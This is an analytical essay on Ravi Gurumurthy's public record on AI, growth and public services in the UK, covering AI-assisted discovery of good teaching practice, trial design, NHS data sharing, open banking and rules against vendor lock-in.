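# Ravi Gurumurthy on AI, public services and state capacity in the UK

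## Gurumurthy's work and his public record on AI and government

Ravi Gurumurthy is the chief executive of Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation that works mainly on health, education and clean energy. His background is in policy, and AI is a fairly small part of what he writes and speaks about. His interest in it grows out of older concerns about how governments find out what works and why the British economy has grown so slowly. He has suggested that AI could let public services learn from their own best staff. He has also argued that Britain needs common data standards, government contracts that allow a change of supplier, and more competence within the state.

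### Career and current roles

Gurumurthy started out as a researcher at the think tank Demos and worked in government from 1999 to 2013. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, in its profile *Ravi Gurumurthy*, credits him with leading the creation of the Every Child Matters reform of children's services and the world's first legally binding climate legislation. He also advised David Miliband when Miliband was foreign secretary, and was director of strategy at the former energy and climate department. In local government, he was head of policy and equalities in the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham. In 2013 he moved to the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, where he co-founded a lab that designed products and services for people affected by crises in more than 40 countries.

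Gurumurthy joined Nesta in December 2019. He replaced Geoff Mulgan, who had led the organisation since 2011, according to the recruitment firm Saxton Bampfylde in *Nesta announces Ravi Gurumurthy as new Chief Executive*. He also runs the Behavioural Insights Team, the "Nudge Unit" that began inside 10 Downing Street and is now a Nesta subsidiary with about 250 staff.

Gurumurthy holds two public appointments alongside these jobs. He has been lead non-executive at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero since 1 May 2025, on a term that runs to 1 May 2028. The department says he is deputy chair of its board, chairs its talent and succession committee, and assesses its top official every year. The Org's directory entry, *Ravi Gurumurthy*, gives 1 August 2025 as the date he joined the board of NHS England. He held both posts in June 2026, when he published his main essay on Britain's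 future. Nuffield College still listed both as current in July, which is the latest confirmation of the NHS post.

The NHS role matters because Gurumurthy's most ambitious proposal on data concerns NHS records. He wants patients to be able to share them with trusted apps and services, and he describes the NHS as a "single trusted custodian" of health data. Helping to govern the NHS probably gives him a better view than most essayists have of what the records could be used for, but it also gives him a reason to think well of the NHS as their custodian. Prospect, which published the essay, disclosed both appointments on its podcast page and noted that he was writing in a personal capacity, so the proposal shouldn't be taken as NHS England's policy or Nesta's. Nesta calls itself politically neutral, whereas the essay openly advises the Labour Party.

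### The record in date order

The record begins with an interview Gurumurthy gave to Tom Hashemi for *Policy Unstuck*, a newsletter from the communications agency Cast from Clay. It exists in two undated versions with the same text. One of them, Cast from Clay's *Lessons from an innovation agency chief executive*, was online by 16 November 2024, and in it Gurumurthy talks about recording lessons during Covid as a past event. The interview therefore took place between the pandemic and autumn 2024. Most of it is about how to get policy adopted. In the one paragraph on AI, he imagines services that constantly look for unusually good practice, test it and spread it, and he gives a classroom example. He presents this as something "you could imagine" rather than as a forecast.

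The other version of the interview, Hashemi's *Reverse engineer policy from practice*, takes its title from the idea that links the AI paragraph to the rest. Gurumurthy complains that policymakers legislate before they know the answer. He would rather find something that works on the ground and then ask which law, funding rule or regulation would let it grow. In his example, on food, Nesta works with a supermarket brand to make its shops more nutritious, then with investors to agree on one metric for all shops, and then with government to make that metric compulsory. On this view, AI would make it faster to find out what works before legislating.

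His signed writing over the following months was about subjects other than AI. In January 2025 Gurumurthy (2025) announced on the social network Bluesky a fortnightly Substack newsletter called *Policy Fix*. The posts he advertised there up to May covered overconfidence, free heat pumps for installers, government strategy, obesity, friendship and social mobility, and Labour's lack of money. The local government magazine The MJ lists four articles under *Ravi Gurumurthy* between October 2024 and June 2025, on national missions, neighbourhoods and electric heating. Later Substack posts may discuss AI, but he appears to have no signed article or speech with AI as its main theme.

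Nesta publishes on AI under names other than Gurumurthy's. In the MJ article *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Peach reported Nesta polling in which 41% of the British public saw AI in the public sector as dangerous or unproven and 29% saw it as transformative. In May 2026 Nesta released a podcast episode, *How to make the UK a world leader in public sector AI*, in which the host, Joe Owen, talked to James Kuht, who runs an AI training company, and Mallory Durran, who had led the government's Incubator for AI before joining Nesta. Gurumurthy did not take part. Views from either source belong to the people who expressed them, even where he might well agree.

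Gurumurthy's longest direct argument is *A plan for Britain*, Prospect's cover essay in June 2026, which he wrote before Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, became prime minister. After Burnham took office, Gurumurthy recorded ten episodes of the podcast *The Fix* on Burnham's first 100 days. They were released between 28 July and 24 September and last nearly eight hours in total. According to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Fix*, a catalogue that reproduces Nesta's episode notes, only one has AI as its main subject, a 36-minute conversation with Mulgan, his predecessor. In another, with the former deputy national security adviser Jonathan Black, two chapters totalling about six minutes cover AI and Britain's dependence on American models. Gurumurthy also discussed the risks of powerful AI with the filmmaker and peer Beeban Kidron, and common data standards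 with Durran.

A successor series, *The Fix with Ravi Gurumurthy*, opened on 21 October 2026 with Peter Kyle, a former technology secretary and business secretary. According to Nesta's notes, Kyle set out how Britain could make the most of AI.

By length, the record is mostly Gurumurthy interviewing other people. His direct arguments about AI are limited to one paragraph in the Hashemi interview, the essay's section on data and government contracts, and some scattered sentences elsewhere in the essay. The podcasts show which questions he thinks are important, but they are much weaker evidence of what he believes. Hosts often state a view to get a reply, and Nesta's notes on the Mulgan episode mostly credit its themes to "our duo" without separating the two men.

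### The essay's governing idea

Gurumurthy addresses the essay to whoever leads Labour next. He argues that the government came to power without a plan, and that both Burnham's "Manchesterism" and Tony Blair's "radical centre" are clearer about what they are against than what they are for. He proposes "market socialism", which in economics usually means that the public or the workers own the firms while markets set prices. In Gurumurthy's milder version, firms stay private, and the state provides or mandates the common things that let more of them compete. He would judge any intervention by whether it expands the room for private initiative and competition.

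Gurumurthy says the Chinese state made clean technology its goal and used subsidy, regulation and infrastructure to direct investment there, but let fierce competition decide which carmakers survived instead of protecting one national champion. India, in his account, set no such goal but built public systems for digital identity, payments and data sharing, which kept any private company from owning that layer of the economy. In the UK, he cites the regeneration of Manchester under the council leader Richard Leese and the chief executive Howard Bernstein, which he describes as public action and private enterprise working together.

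These cases show that an active state and a competitive market can go together, but they are weaker evidence that Britain could combine them successfully. Gurumurthy picked the cases because they succeeded, and he does not discuss a government that tried the same mix and failed. The Chinese and Indian policies also differ so much that a minister could not learn from them when to choose a destination and when to stay neutral.

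The essay's plans for housing are also in some tension with its respect for dispersed power. Gurumurthy would have central government decide all developments above 50 or 100 homes, and would strip planning powers from councils that keep missing their targets. If Manchester won't build, he writes, "London should force it to do so". He would presumably reply that local vetoes themselves shut out builders and buyers, and that argument has some merit. But it means that "widening the market" can require a very strong central government.

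### Two routes to growth, and where AI comes in

Gurumurthy argues in the essay that economies grow in two ways. The most advanced firms invent new products and methods, which spread through suppliers, staff changing jobs and imitation, and other firms catch up with what the leaders already do. As evidence of the leaders' importance, he cites a McKinsey Global Institute study of 8,300 large firms in the United States, Germany and the UK, in which fewer than 100 accounted for about two-thirds of productivity gains. He bases his case for catching up on the wide gap between the best firms and the rest, which he calls an opportunity.

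The McKinsey figure supports the first half of this much better than the second. If so few firms produced most of the gains, catching up contributed little in the period studied, and a wide gap may mean that weak firms are hard to improve. The sample also consists of large firms, while many of the businesses policymakers want to help are small. This doesn't refute the catch-up argument, but the argument then depends on whether anyone has an effective way to help weak firms.

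AI is part of both routes, but the firms on each have different needs. At the frontier, Gurumurthy thinks Britain has enough ideas and founders but lacks the practical conditions for companies to grow. An AI company needs computing power, data, homes for its workers and, after it has taken venture funding, investors who will wait for profits while research continues. Firms behind the frontier mostly need to adopt what already works rather than invent anything, and he lists AI alongside better management, automation and logistics. These firms lack the know-how to choose a tool, reorganise the work around it, train people and pay for the change.

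"Supporting AI" covers at least two policies. One is building data centres for laboratories that are short of chips. Another is advising businesses, such as a furniture maker that can't work out which software to buy. Neither policy helps with the other problem, so a government could do well at one and badly at the other.

Gurumurthy sets out seven conditions for growth: power held at the right level of government, talent, housing, cheap electricity, long-term capital, digital infrastructure for data and AI, and a simpler and fairer tax system. Several of these affect AI companies, though he rarely spells out the connection. On talent, he proposes recruiting 20,000 exceptional scientists, engineers, founders and technical leaders by the end of the parliament. Electricity in Britain costs 3.6 times as much as gas, and he wants it cheap enough to make data centres viable. On capital, he reports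 that American investors have a 58% share of late-stage funding rounds above $100 million for British technology companies, while the share of British savings invested in British companies has fallen from around half in the early 2000s to about 4%. He wants to merge pension funds into a few large, independent ones that can hold stakes for decades.

### Why an argument about firms is not yet one about public services

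In the essay, AI is mainly something that companies build or buy. Even the passage on health data is largely about growth. Gurumurthy expects wider sharing of records to bring new health companies and more clinical trials, which would be benefits, but different from a hospital treating more patients or treating them better. His view of AI inside a public service is instead found in the paragraph in the Hashemi interview.

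Some of the reasoning does apply to public services. A weak school or council, like a weak firm, may lack the time and skill to adopt a method that works elsewhere. But a firm that fails to adopt it tends to lose customers to one that does, and a hospital or planning office faces much less of that pressure. Somebody in government has to notice the better method, pay for it and get people to change how they work.

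The ability to do this is usually called state capacity. Pahlka (2024), a fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, defines it as a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. For Gurumurthy's purposes, it is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do through its own people, institutions, data and systems. This narrower definition fits his essay, which ends by criticising a state that has come to see itself as a contracting authority. A department that got good results by hiring consultants would meet Pahlka's definition, at least until the contract ran out, but he would still be worried about it. His whole programme depends on state capacity, since pension reform, energy planning and data standards all need capable officials, and he says Britain has neglected it for decades.

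Whether AI helps a public service depends on its effect on productivity, which is the quantity of the service delivered, adjusted for quality, divided by the staff, money and equipment used. Government evidence on AI often measures something narrower. *Innovation and prototyping*, part of the UK government's roadmap for digital government, describes Extract, a tool that digitises planning documents. Early testing suggested that Extract could do in under a minute a task that takes one to two hours by hand. That is a large time saving on the task, but it doesn't measure how many planning decisions are made.

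In a hypothetical office, ten planners decide 1,000 applications a year, and a new tool frees a tenth of their time. If they still decide 1,000 applications and spend the spare hours on work that makes no difference to applicants or residents, productivity falls slightly, because the office now pays for the tool. If they use the time to decide 1,100 applications to the same standard, output per planner rises by 10%. If one planner moves to other work and the remaining nine still decide 1,000, it rises by about 11%. In both cases, the cost of the tool and any drop in the quality of decisions reduce the gain. If applications mostly wait for a highways report or a committee date, faster digitising may produce no extra decisions.

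## Using AI to find, test and spread good practice in public services

The search for good practice that Gurumurthy describes in the Hashemi interview would change what staff do, whereas Extract speeds up a task that planning staff already do. His one example, from schools, is only a few sentences long, but it is specific enough to check because each step depends on an assumption that could be false.

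### The classroom example

Gurumurthy says "you can already identify" the best teachers of deprived pupils, but their pupils' results don't show how they teach. Schools were recording lessons during Covid, he says, and language-processing software could turn the recordings into data on how each teacher taught. An analyst could then look for practices that go with good results. Gurumurthy doesn't name one, but if the best maths teachers were found to ask pupils to explain their answers often, for example, he would want to test that practice "more rigorously before scaling".

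The three activities he names are positive deviance, A/B testing and diffusion. Positive deviance is when some practitioners get unusually good results with the same resources and in the same conditions as others. One example would be a teacher whose deprived pupils make much more progress than similar pupils in other classes at the same school. A teacher who got those results with a class of 12 wouldn't count, because colleagues can't get a smaller class by teaching differently.

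An A/B test assigns people or sites at random to one of two versions of a service. For example, half of a group of schools might train their maths teachers to ask for explanations while the other half carry on as before. Because the schools are assigned at random, an evaluator can attribute clearly better results in the first half to the training. Diffusion is the spread of a practice from the places where it worked to the rest of the service, in this case through teacher training, coaching or software that prompts teachers.

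AI would help most with observing what teachers do, the step between measuring results and testing practices. *I Code or AI Code* (2026), which compares AI and human ratings of lessons, describes classroom observation as resource-intensive and dependent on trained observers. Software could observe thousands of teachers for the cost of having people observe a few hundred.

Gurumurthy asks for a test, which deals with the most obvious objection, that an association doesn't prove a cause. The harder questions are whether the search would turn up practices worth testing and whether a school system could afford the tests. He was still interested in the idea in September 2026, when he and Geoff Mulgan discussed it for about five minutes on Nesta's *The Fix*, under the chapter title "Public services that continuously learn". The episode notes don't record what either man concluded.

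### Finding the best teachers

The usual way to measure a teacher's contribution is "value added", which compares pupils' results with what their earlier scores would predict. This removes some of the advantage of teaching pupils who were already doing well, but it leaves confounders, which are other causes that are linked to having a particular teacher and also affect results. For example, a head may give the most difficult class to the most experienced teacher, some parents pay for tutors, and a school with a good behaviour policy makes all its teachers look better.

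Luck is a separate problem, and it is worse when measuring results for deprived pupils because each class has fewer of them. Suppose, for illustration, that teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that individual pupils' results scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.75 for reasons unrelated to the teacher. In a class of 25, the standard deviation of the average scatter is 0.75/√25 = 0.15, so luck accounts for half of the variance in teachers' measured results. A teacher who comes out 0.4 above average this year should expect to be about 0.2 above it next year, a fall that statisticians call regression to the mean.

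If the analyst counts only deprived pupils and the class has six, the scatter doubles to about 0.31. Only about a fifth of the teacher's apparent advantage is then real, so the expected figure for next year is below 0.1. Three years of results, covering 18 deprived pupils, would raise the real share to roughly 40%. The phrase "you can already identify" is therefore too confident for one year of data, though more reasonable for a teacher with a long record.

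The analyst could partly avoid this problem by relating practices to results across all teachers instead of picking out the best ones. With enough recordings, much of the luck would average out. But this approach loses some of the appeal of positive deviance, which is that a few exceptional people may be doing something nobody else does.

It also needs results and recordings for the same teachers, and few researchers have both. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses an American dataset covering roughly 350 maths teachers in four school districts over three years, and describes it as one of only two education datasets that combine measures of teaching practice, material from real classrooms and pupils' learning outcomes at scale. Covid recordings are a poor substitute in England, because the government cancelled GCSEs, A-levels and primary school tests in the summers of 2020 and 2021. This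 leaves no national test results to match to the lessons for much of the period Gurumurthy has in mind. Online lessons also show little of how a teacher manages a classroom.

### What AI can get from a lesson

Even an ordinary classroom recording loses information when software transcribes it. In the American dataset, the human raters watched videos of the lessons, while *Knowledge without Wisdom* gives the AI models transcripts. A transcript may include the teacher's question but leave out the raised hands, the worksheet on the desk and the look that stopped pupils talking.

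The ratings in *I Code or AI Code* fit that worry. The paper used GPT-5 to score transcripts from early childhood classrooms with the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), a standard measure of how teachers and children interact. The model's scores were closer to those of human raters on emotional support and on how teachers use feedback to extend children's learning. They differed more on interactions that were procedural or depended on context, many of which concerned how the teacher organised the class. The paper recommends using AI for preliminary screening and to prompt teachers' reflection, but advises against using it for high-stakes evaluation. Preliminary screening is close to what Gurumurthy needs, since a trial would follow.

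Even "substantial" agreement between AI and human raters can also leave many disagreements. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had two OpenAI models sort audio transcripts from physics education by theme. After the researchers tuned the prompts and settings, agreement with human coding was substantial on three themes and moderate on a fourth. "Substantial" here means a kappa above 0.6, a score that discounts the matches two raters would reach by guessing. If guessing would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.6 means that the raters disagree on 20% of passages. Newer models may do better, but random mistakes at that rate would hide many weak associations between practice and results.

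Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can create associations that aren't there. The best evidence on them comes from a different task, marking essays. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that no model or prompt was best at every institution. All the models scored weak work too high and strong work too low, and they rewarded linguistic features more than human markers did. An AI rater with the same biases would understate how differently the best teachers teach, and might overrate teachers who speak fluently. A school system would have to check the software against human observers in many kinds of school, since good agreement in one is weak evidence of good agreement in another.

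Another difficulty with using scales like CLASS for discovery is that they measure how closely a lesson matches something experts already value. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such rating, which include a definition of good feedback, sample passages with their scores, and a request for a whole number from 1 to 7. Gurumurthy hopes to find things that experts have missed. For that, an analyst would have to ask a model for any difference it can find between the best teachers' lessons and everyone else's, which could produce a very long list.

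### Permission to record

All of this requires recordings of teachers and children, and Gurumurthy doesn't discuss their consent in the interview. Parents and staff could easily accept a school recording lessons for pupils stuck at home, but using those recordings to rank teachers is a different purpose, which the school would need to justify separately. UK data protection law gives researchers more freedom to reuse personal data than it gives employers making decisions about named staff.

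Consent is also difficult in practice. A teacher may not feel free to refuse a head who decides on promotions, and one family's refusal can affect the recording of a whole class. If confident teachers agree and struggling ones decline, the analyst will have plenty of recordings of good lessons but few of weaker ones to compare them with. Removing names from transcripts helps, but somebody still has to record and transcribe the children's voices first.

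The purpose of the recordings affects the data too. Teachers who know that software is counting their open questions for their appraisal will ask more of them, whether or not these help. A research project that kept individual scores from managers would probably record lessons that are more typical and attract more volunteers, but a head would find it harder to use the findings to help a particular teacher.

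### How many practices, and how many classes

When analysts test a long list of practices, some will look effective by chance. Suppose an analyst tests 200 practices, none of which makes any difference, and flags each one whose result is so good that chance alone would produce one at least that good less than 5% of the time. About 10 will be flagged. If 10 of the 200 do work and the search finds eight of them, the other 190 will still produce nine or ten false leads, so more than half of the flagged practices will be useless.

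The analyst can easily remove most of these flukes by searching one half of the recordings and checking the results in the other half. This check does not remove confounding, which is present in both halves. Teachers who ask for explanations may have calmer classes, which leave time for explanations, and the calm may be what helps pupils learn. Only an experiment can show whether this is so, which is why Gurumurthy's insistence on testing is so important to the proposal.

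The experiment has to be large. Suppose that a practice raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the number of pupils in each arm of the trial is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This formula is for trials that assign pupils one by one, but a trial of a teaching method has to assign whole classes. Pupils in the same class tend to get similar results, so each extra pupil adds less information. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes (an intraclass correlation of 0.15) and each class has 25 pupils, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many pupils. That is about 7,200 pupils or 290 classes per arm, and about 580 classes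 in total.

A real trial would adjust for pupils' earlier scores and so need fewer classes. If those scores explained half of the variation, both within classes and between them, about 145 classes per arm would be enough. That is still a lot of schools for one practice, and the results would take most of a school year. "Constant" A/B testing suits a website better than a classroom, because a website can test a new button on a million visitors in an afternoon.

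The idea could still be practical. Much of the cost of a trial goes on recruiting schools and testing pupils, and a national school system already tests its pupils. If schools agreed in advance to random assignment, and evaluators used results the system already collects, each extra trial could be fairly cheap. But making these arrangements is administrative work, and better language models would contribute little to it.

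### Getting other teachers to change

The best evidence for the proposal concerns its last stage. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) summarises several trials of AI systems that give teachers feedback or advice. Demszky and colleagues (2025) studied 369 maths and science teachers in the United States. Over five months, some received automated reports on their "focusing questions", which probe what a pupil is thinking, and their use of these questions rose by 20%. In an earlier trial with 414 instructors on an online platform, Demszky and colleagues (2023) found that similar feedback made instructors build on students' ideas 10% more often and that students were more satisfied with the course.

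So cheap automated feedback can change how people teach. The clearest evidence on whether pupils learn more as a result comes from tutoring. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a two-month trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Some of the tutors had Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what an expert might say next during a session. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 7 points for pupils of less experienced tutors and 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. In a South Korean study of 234 home tutors and 2,220 pupils, Kim and colleagues (2021) sent tutors weekly AI reports on pupils' progress for 12 weeks, and test results improved.

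Tutor CoPilot comes closest to diffusion as Gurumurthy describes it. It passes on expert practice and helps most where existing practice is weakest. The setting was easier than a school, though, because a tutor typing messages to one pupil has much more time to read and use a suggestion on screen than a teacher with 30 children in the room.

A newer trial in Türkiye had less encouraging results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a November 2026 update of the same Stanford review, report that Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary school teachers a general AI support tool. The teachers used it mainly to generate materials, which they accepted with little revision. Average test scores didn't change significantly, but pupils in general lost motivation, and scores fell among pupils of below-median teachers, whom spreading good practice is supposed to help. Walker and colleagues suggest that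 the results may differ from Tutor CoPilot's because of the tools, the tasks or the expertise that teachers need to use them, but say that it's impossible to tell which from these studies. The results suggest that specific advice at the right moment is more likely to help than a general assistant, but two trials are limited evidence.

Teachers also decide for themselves how much to use a tool. In a trial with 259 science teachers in England, Roy and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT saved them about 25 minutes a week on preparing lessons, but the share of lessons they used it for fell from 39% to 29% over ten weeks. Fesler and colleagues think the teachers had learned where it was worth using. If so, partial adoption may be good judgement, and a ministry would be wrong to aim for 100%.

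All of this rests on a small body of research. The Stanford repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026, and Walker and colleagues count 52 with strong causal evidence, or about 3%. Only 12 of the 52 cover tools for educators. This count slightly understates the evidence relevant to Gurumurthy's idea, because the November update excluded older, non-generative software for analysing transcripts. Still, none of the 12 studies starts with recordings of unusually successful teachers, extracts a new practice and tests it with other teachers. Researchers have tried parts of the sequence separately, mostly with practices they already believed in.

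### Working policy out from practice

Gurumurthy would bring in policymakers once a trial had succeeded, to "reverse engineer policy from practice". If asking for explanations passed its trial, the government could add it to teacher training, pay for coaches or tell inspectors to look for it. Officials would at least know that the practice had worked somewhere.

This sequence has two weaknesses. First, a trial shows that a practice works for teachers who have been trained in it, usually in schools that volunteered. A rule that makes every teacher use it is a different intervention, and some will comply in form only, for example by asking "why?" after each answer with no interest in the reply. The government would therefore need to test the rule or the coaching fund as well as the practice. Second, some decisions have no local practice to copy, such as changing a national exam, which no teacher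 can try out. Even where there is local practice, a search among existing staff finds the best of what people already do, which may be well short of what they could do.

*Test and learn* (2025), a playbook from Gurumurthy's own organisations, Nesta and the Behavioural Insights Team, argues that government should make more use of frequent small tests of a policy's main assumptions, both before and during its expansion. It credits this approach with rescuing Universal Credit, the benefits reform that officials had planned in the traditional way and that ran into serious trouble in the mid-2010s, but says such cases remain the exception. Both organisations run tests of this kind, so they have experience of the approach and an interest in promoting it.

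On Nesta's podcast about public-sector AI, Mallory Durran gave a plausible reason for the reluctance. She said that a government that evaluates a policy spends money and may learn that the policy failed, which is frightening in a short parliamentary term. AI could make promising practices much cheaper to find, but a failed trial would be no easier for a minister to announce, and a service that tested constantly would have failures to announce every year.

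## Health data, common standards and dependence on technology suppliers

A public service that tests constantly needs data that all its sites record in the same way. Mallory Durran told Gurumurthy on Nesta's podcast in July 2026 that when she joined the government, she hoped to forecast how patients would move through hospitals in winter, but found that hospitals hadn't agreed on what individual variables meant. If, for example, one hospital records a discharge when the doctor signs the form and another when the patient leaves the building, software may show a difference in care where only the recording differs.

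Gurumurthy sets out his remedy in the part of his Prospect essay headed "Digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the data, standards, computing and AI models it relies on. He thinks the debate about public control focuses too much on who owns the last century's utilities. For digital services, he wants the state to own or mandate common standards and infrastructure, and private firms to compete to offer services that use them. He told the economist Tony Curzon Price on Nesta's podcast that public control of the digital world was "arguably more important" than adjusting the regulation of old utilities.

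Shared systems and rules of this kind, such as those for identity, payments or data sharing, are usually called digital public infrastructure. Gurumurthy asked Durran whether it was more like a road or regulation, and she said it was a mixture. The mix affects the cost, because a government that mandates a standard mostly needs clear rules and a regulator to enforce them, while one that builds a payment system also has to run it.

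### What open banking achieved

Gurumurthy's British example is open banking, launched in 2018, which lets customers share bank data through common standards with firms approved by the Financial Conduct Authority. A customer who wants a budgeting app to read her current account chooses her bank in the app, logs in with the bank and approves the request. The bank issues a digital key that lets the app fetch the data she agreed to share, and the app never sees her password. The big banks all present names, dates and balances in the same format, so the app's developer can write one connection for all of them.

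Durran pointed out that banks can still buy cloud services from American companies, as long as those services meet the British standards. This makes open banking attractive as a model of sovereignty, because Britain controls the rules without having to own the cloud infrastructure.

In the essay, Gurumurthy reports that 15 million people a month use open banking and that new providers have built a £4bn ecosystem around it. The user figure matches the count announced in July 2025 by Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standards. That count adds up each bank's users, so it probably includes some people twice. Gurumurthy doesn't specify whether the £4bn is the providers' revenue, their market value or the money they have raised. Durran gave Monzo and Revolut as examples of the growth that followed open banking, but both companies started in 2015, before the standards existed.

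Gurumurthy was less enthusiastic on the podcast. He put it to Durran that many people think open banking was "a sort of half-victory" whose full benefits never arrived. She replied that "a victory is a victory", but said smaller firms had seen the quality of implementation vary with how hard the government pushed. She gave parking as an example of what happens without a push. Some councils let drivers use one app for several providers and others don't, probably because nobody has the power to make them all join. If she is right, a health standard that was optional for hospitals and software firms would also be only partly adopted.

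### The Indian example

Gurumurthy's other model is Namma Yatri, an app that launched in Bengaluru in 2022. Its developers worked with the city's autorickshaw drivers' union and built it on India's government-backed open infrastructure. The app connected passengers directly with drivers, who paid no commission. Gurumurthy writes that within two years Uber had to stop charging drivers a daily commission. On the podcast he said only that Uber "had to drop that down".

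Uber did change its charges, but the essay reverses the details. In February 2025, a little over two years after Namma Yatri's launch, Uber replaced its commission on autorickshaw fares in India with a flat daily fee for drivers. Namma Yatri had also introduced a small subscription fee by then, so its drivers didn't keep quite all of their fares either.

The general point still holds, because competition did push Uber towards a model that lets busy drivers keep more of their fares. It is less clear how much public infrastructure contributed, since Rapido, a private Indian rival, had already moved to flat fees. Gurumurthy also writes that the state did not ban Uber, but in October 2022 Karnataka's transport department ordered Uber, Ola and Rapido to stop offering autorickshaws. The companies went to court and kept operating, and the state then capped the fee they could add to a fare at 5%.

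Durran attributed India's success to the firm conditions the government set for entering the market. Drivers could take their licence details and passenger ratings from one app to another, she said, so they kept their reputation when they left a platform. Gurumurthy raised the main doubt about copying India. He said its digital payments were so valuable partly because people had few alternatives, whereas Britain had already solved some of the same problems in other ways, "possibly suboptimally". Durran agreed that building on legacy systems is harder than starting from scratch, especially where 15 versions of the same thing have developed separately.

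### One patient and one app

Gurumurthy's plan for patients to share their NHS records with apps would also cover genetic information and data from wearable devices.

A hypothetical patient, Sarah, has type 2 diabetes and wears a glucose sensor. She wants an app that can work out why her readings are high on some days. She logs in through the NHS and agrees to share her blood tests and prescriptions for a year, but not her mental health notes. The app fetches the records in a standard format and uses an AI model to compare them with the sensor data. It then suggests she ask her GP about the timing of one of her medicines. If she prefers a rival app six months later, she can give it the same access and cancel the first app's.

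Sarah gets advice that neither her surgery nor the sensor's maker could easily have given her, and a small company can compete for her custom without first negotiating with the NHS. But her records are now on that company's servers. Cancelling access stops the app from fetching new data but doesn't delete the company's copies, so the scheme would need a rule on deletion and somebody to check that it's followed. If she shares genetic data, she also reveals something about her brother, who hasn't consented. And if a diagnosis leaks, nobody can reverse the harm in the way a bank can refund a stolen payment.

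Health apps would therefore need a regulator to do what the Financial Conduct Authority does for finance. Gurumurthy doesn't name one in the essay. He cites the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, as proof that Britain can set up a world-leading technical institution quickly, but licensing health apps and inspecting them year after year is a rather different job.

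### Analysing records without releasing them

Gurumurthy also praises OpenSAFELY, which let researchers analyse 60 million NHS records during the pandemic without the data leaving the NHS. In practice, the records stay in the data centres of the companies that already host them for GPs. A researcher writes the analysis using dummy data and submits the code, which runs on the real records inside the secure system. Staff check that the resulting tables don't identify anyone before releasing them. The system keeps a public log of the code that researchers run.

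OpenSAFELY is close to the reverse of Sarah's app. A researcher could use it to find out whether people on her medicine go to hospital more often, but Sarah couldn't use it to learn anything about herself. It covers nearly everybody, whereas patients who choose to share records with an app will probably be younger and keener on technology than average, which would bias any research based on their records. But OpenSAFELY doesn't ask each patient for permission, so the public has to trust the people who approve the projects. Its main privacy risk is that someone could recognise a patient in a table that describes very few people, while the risk with apps is that companies will lose, misuse or sell whole records.

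Gurumurthy hopes to bring more clinical trials to the UK. He reports that commercial trials there fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2021, and that the country dropped from fourth in the world to tenth. The pandemic disrupted trials unrelated to Covid in 2020 and 2021, so poor access to data can explain only part of the fall. Companies running trials mostly need to find out how many suitable patients there are, which they can do with OpenSAFELY's method, and then to invite those patients. A market in consumer health apps might help with the invitations, but the essay would be clearer if Gurumurthy proposed the two systems separately.

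### Is there a single, trusted custodian?

Gurumurthy thinks Britain is unusually well placed for this because the NHS is a "single trusted custodian" of health data, but the NHS is less unified than that suggests. Durran told him, citing a mapping exercise by Health Data Research UK, that a researcher might have to go through 22 different routes to get the data needed to start a trial. In April 2026 an MP described the NHS as "inherently distributed", with trusts in charge of their own IT (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Each GP practice is also legally responsible for its own patients' records.

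Even a shared identifier doesn't guarantee a joined-up record. The NHS recorded Durran as two people when she moved from a student visa to a work visa. When she once went to hospital with a badly cut hand, staff asked which of the two she was. She therefore doesn't think Britain needs a digital ID before it can fix its data, because the old systems would need the same repairs either way.

Gurumurthy could reply that common standards are supposed to solve this problem, and that Britain's 22 routes are at least inside one publicly funded service. That seems right, but it means his reforms would partly have to create the single custodian. Keir Starmer's government had already started on this for researchers in April 2025, when it announced a Health Data Research Service to give them one point of access, with up to £600m from the government and the Wellcome Trust.

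The word "trusted" is also open to question. In June 2026 a health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, told MPs she was "very sorry" about information that NHS England had given to the National Data Guardian, the official who speaks up for patients on confidentiality. Patient Safety Learning's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* reports that NHS England had incorrectly described who could see identifiable patient data on its main hospital data platform. Patients can't give meaningful consent if the organisation holding their data is wrong about who has access, though the error doesn't show that anyone misused a record. Mistrust can also reduce the amount of data available. When the NHS planned in 2021 to pool GP records for research and planning, more than a million people in England opted out within about a month.

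In Nesta's *How Andy Burnham can take back control from Big Tech*, Beeban Kidron, another of Gurumurthy's podcast guests, described a problem with consent. In her example, the owner of a smart thermostat has to accept data sharing with a hundred other companies, and through them with more than a thousand, or the heating doesn't work properly. Consent of this kind protects nobody. A health scheme could forbid apps from demanding data they don't need, and remove those that did, but the protection would then come more from the regulator than from the patient's consent.

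Kidron also sees NHS data as a "sovereign asset" that Britain should use in negotiations with technology companies rather than lose. This conflicts with Gurumurthy's position, although the two sound similar. If Britain bargains with the records, ministers decide who gets them and at what price, whereas his open banking model lets each patient choose who gets theirs, which may well be an American app.

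### The contract rule and Palantir

Gurumurthy wants a rule across government, not just in health, that no department should sign a major contract for data or AI infrastructure unless the system uses open standards and has a "designed-in ability to switch providers". Open standards are published technical rules that any supplier can follow. The rule is meant to prevent vendor lock-in, where a department depends on one supplier because leaving it would cost too much or disrupt the service.

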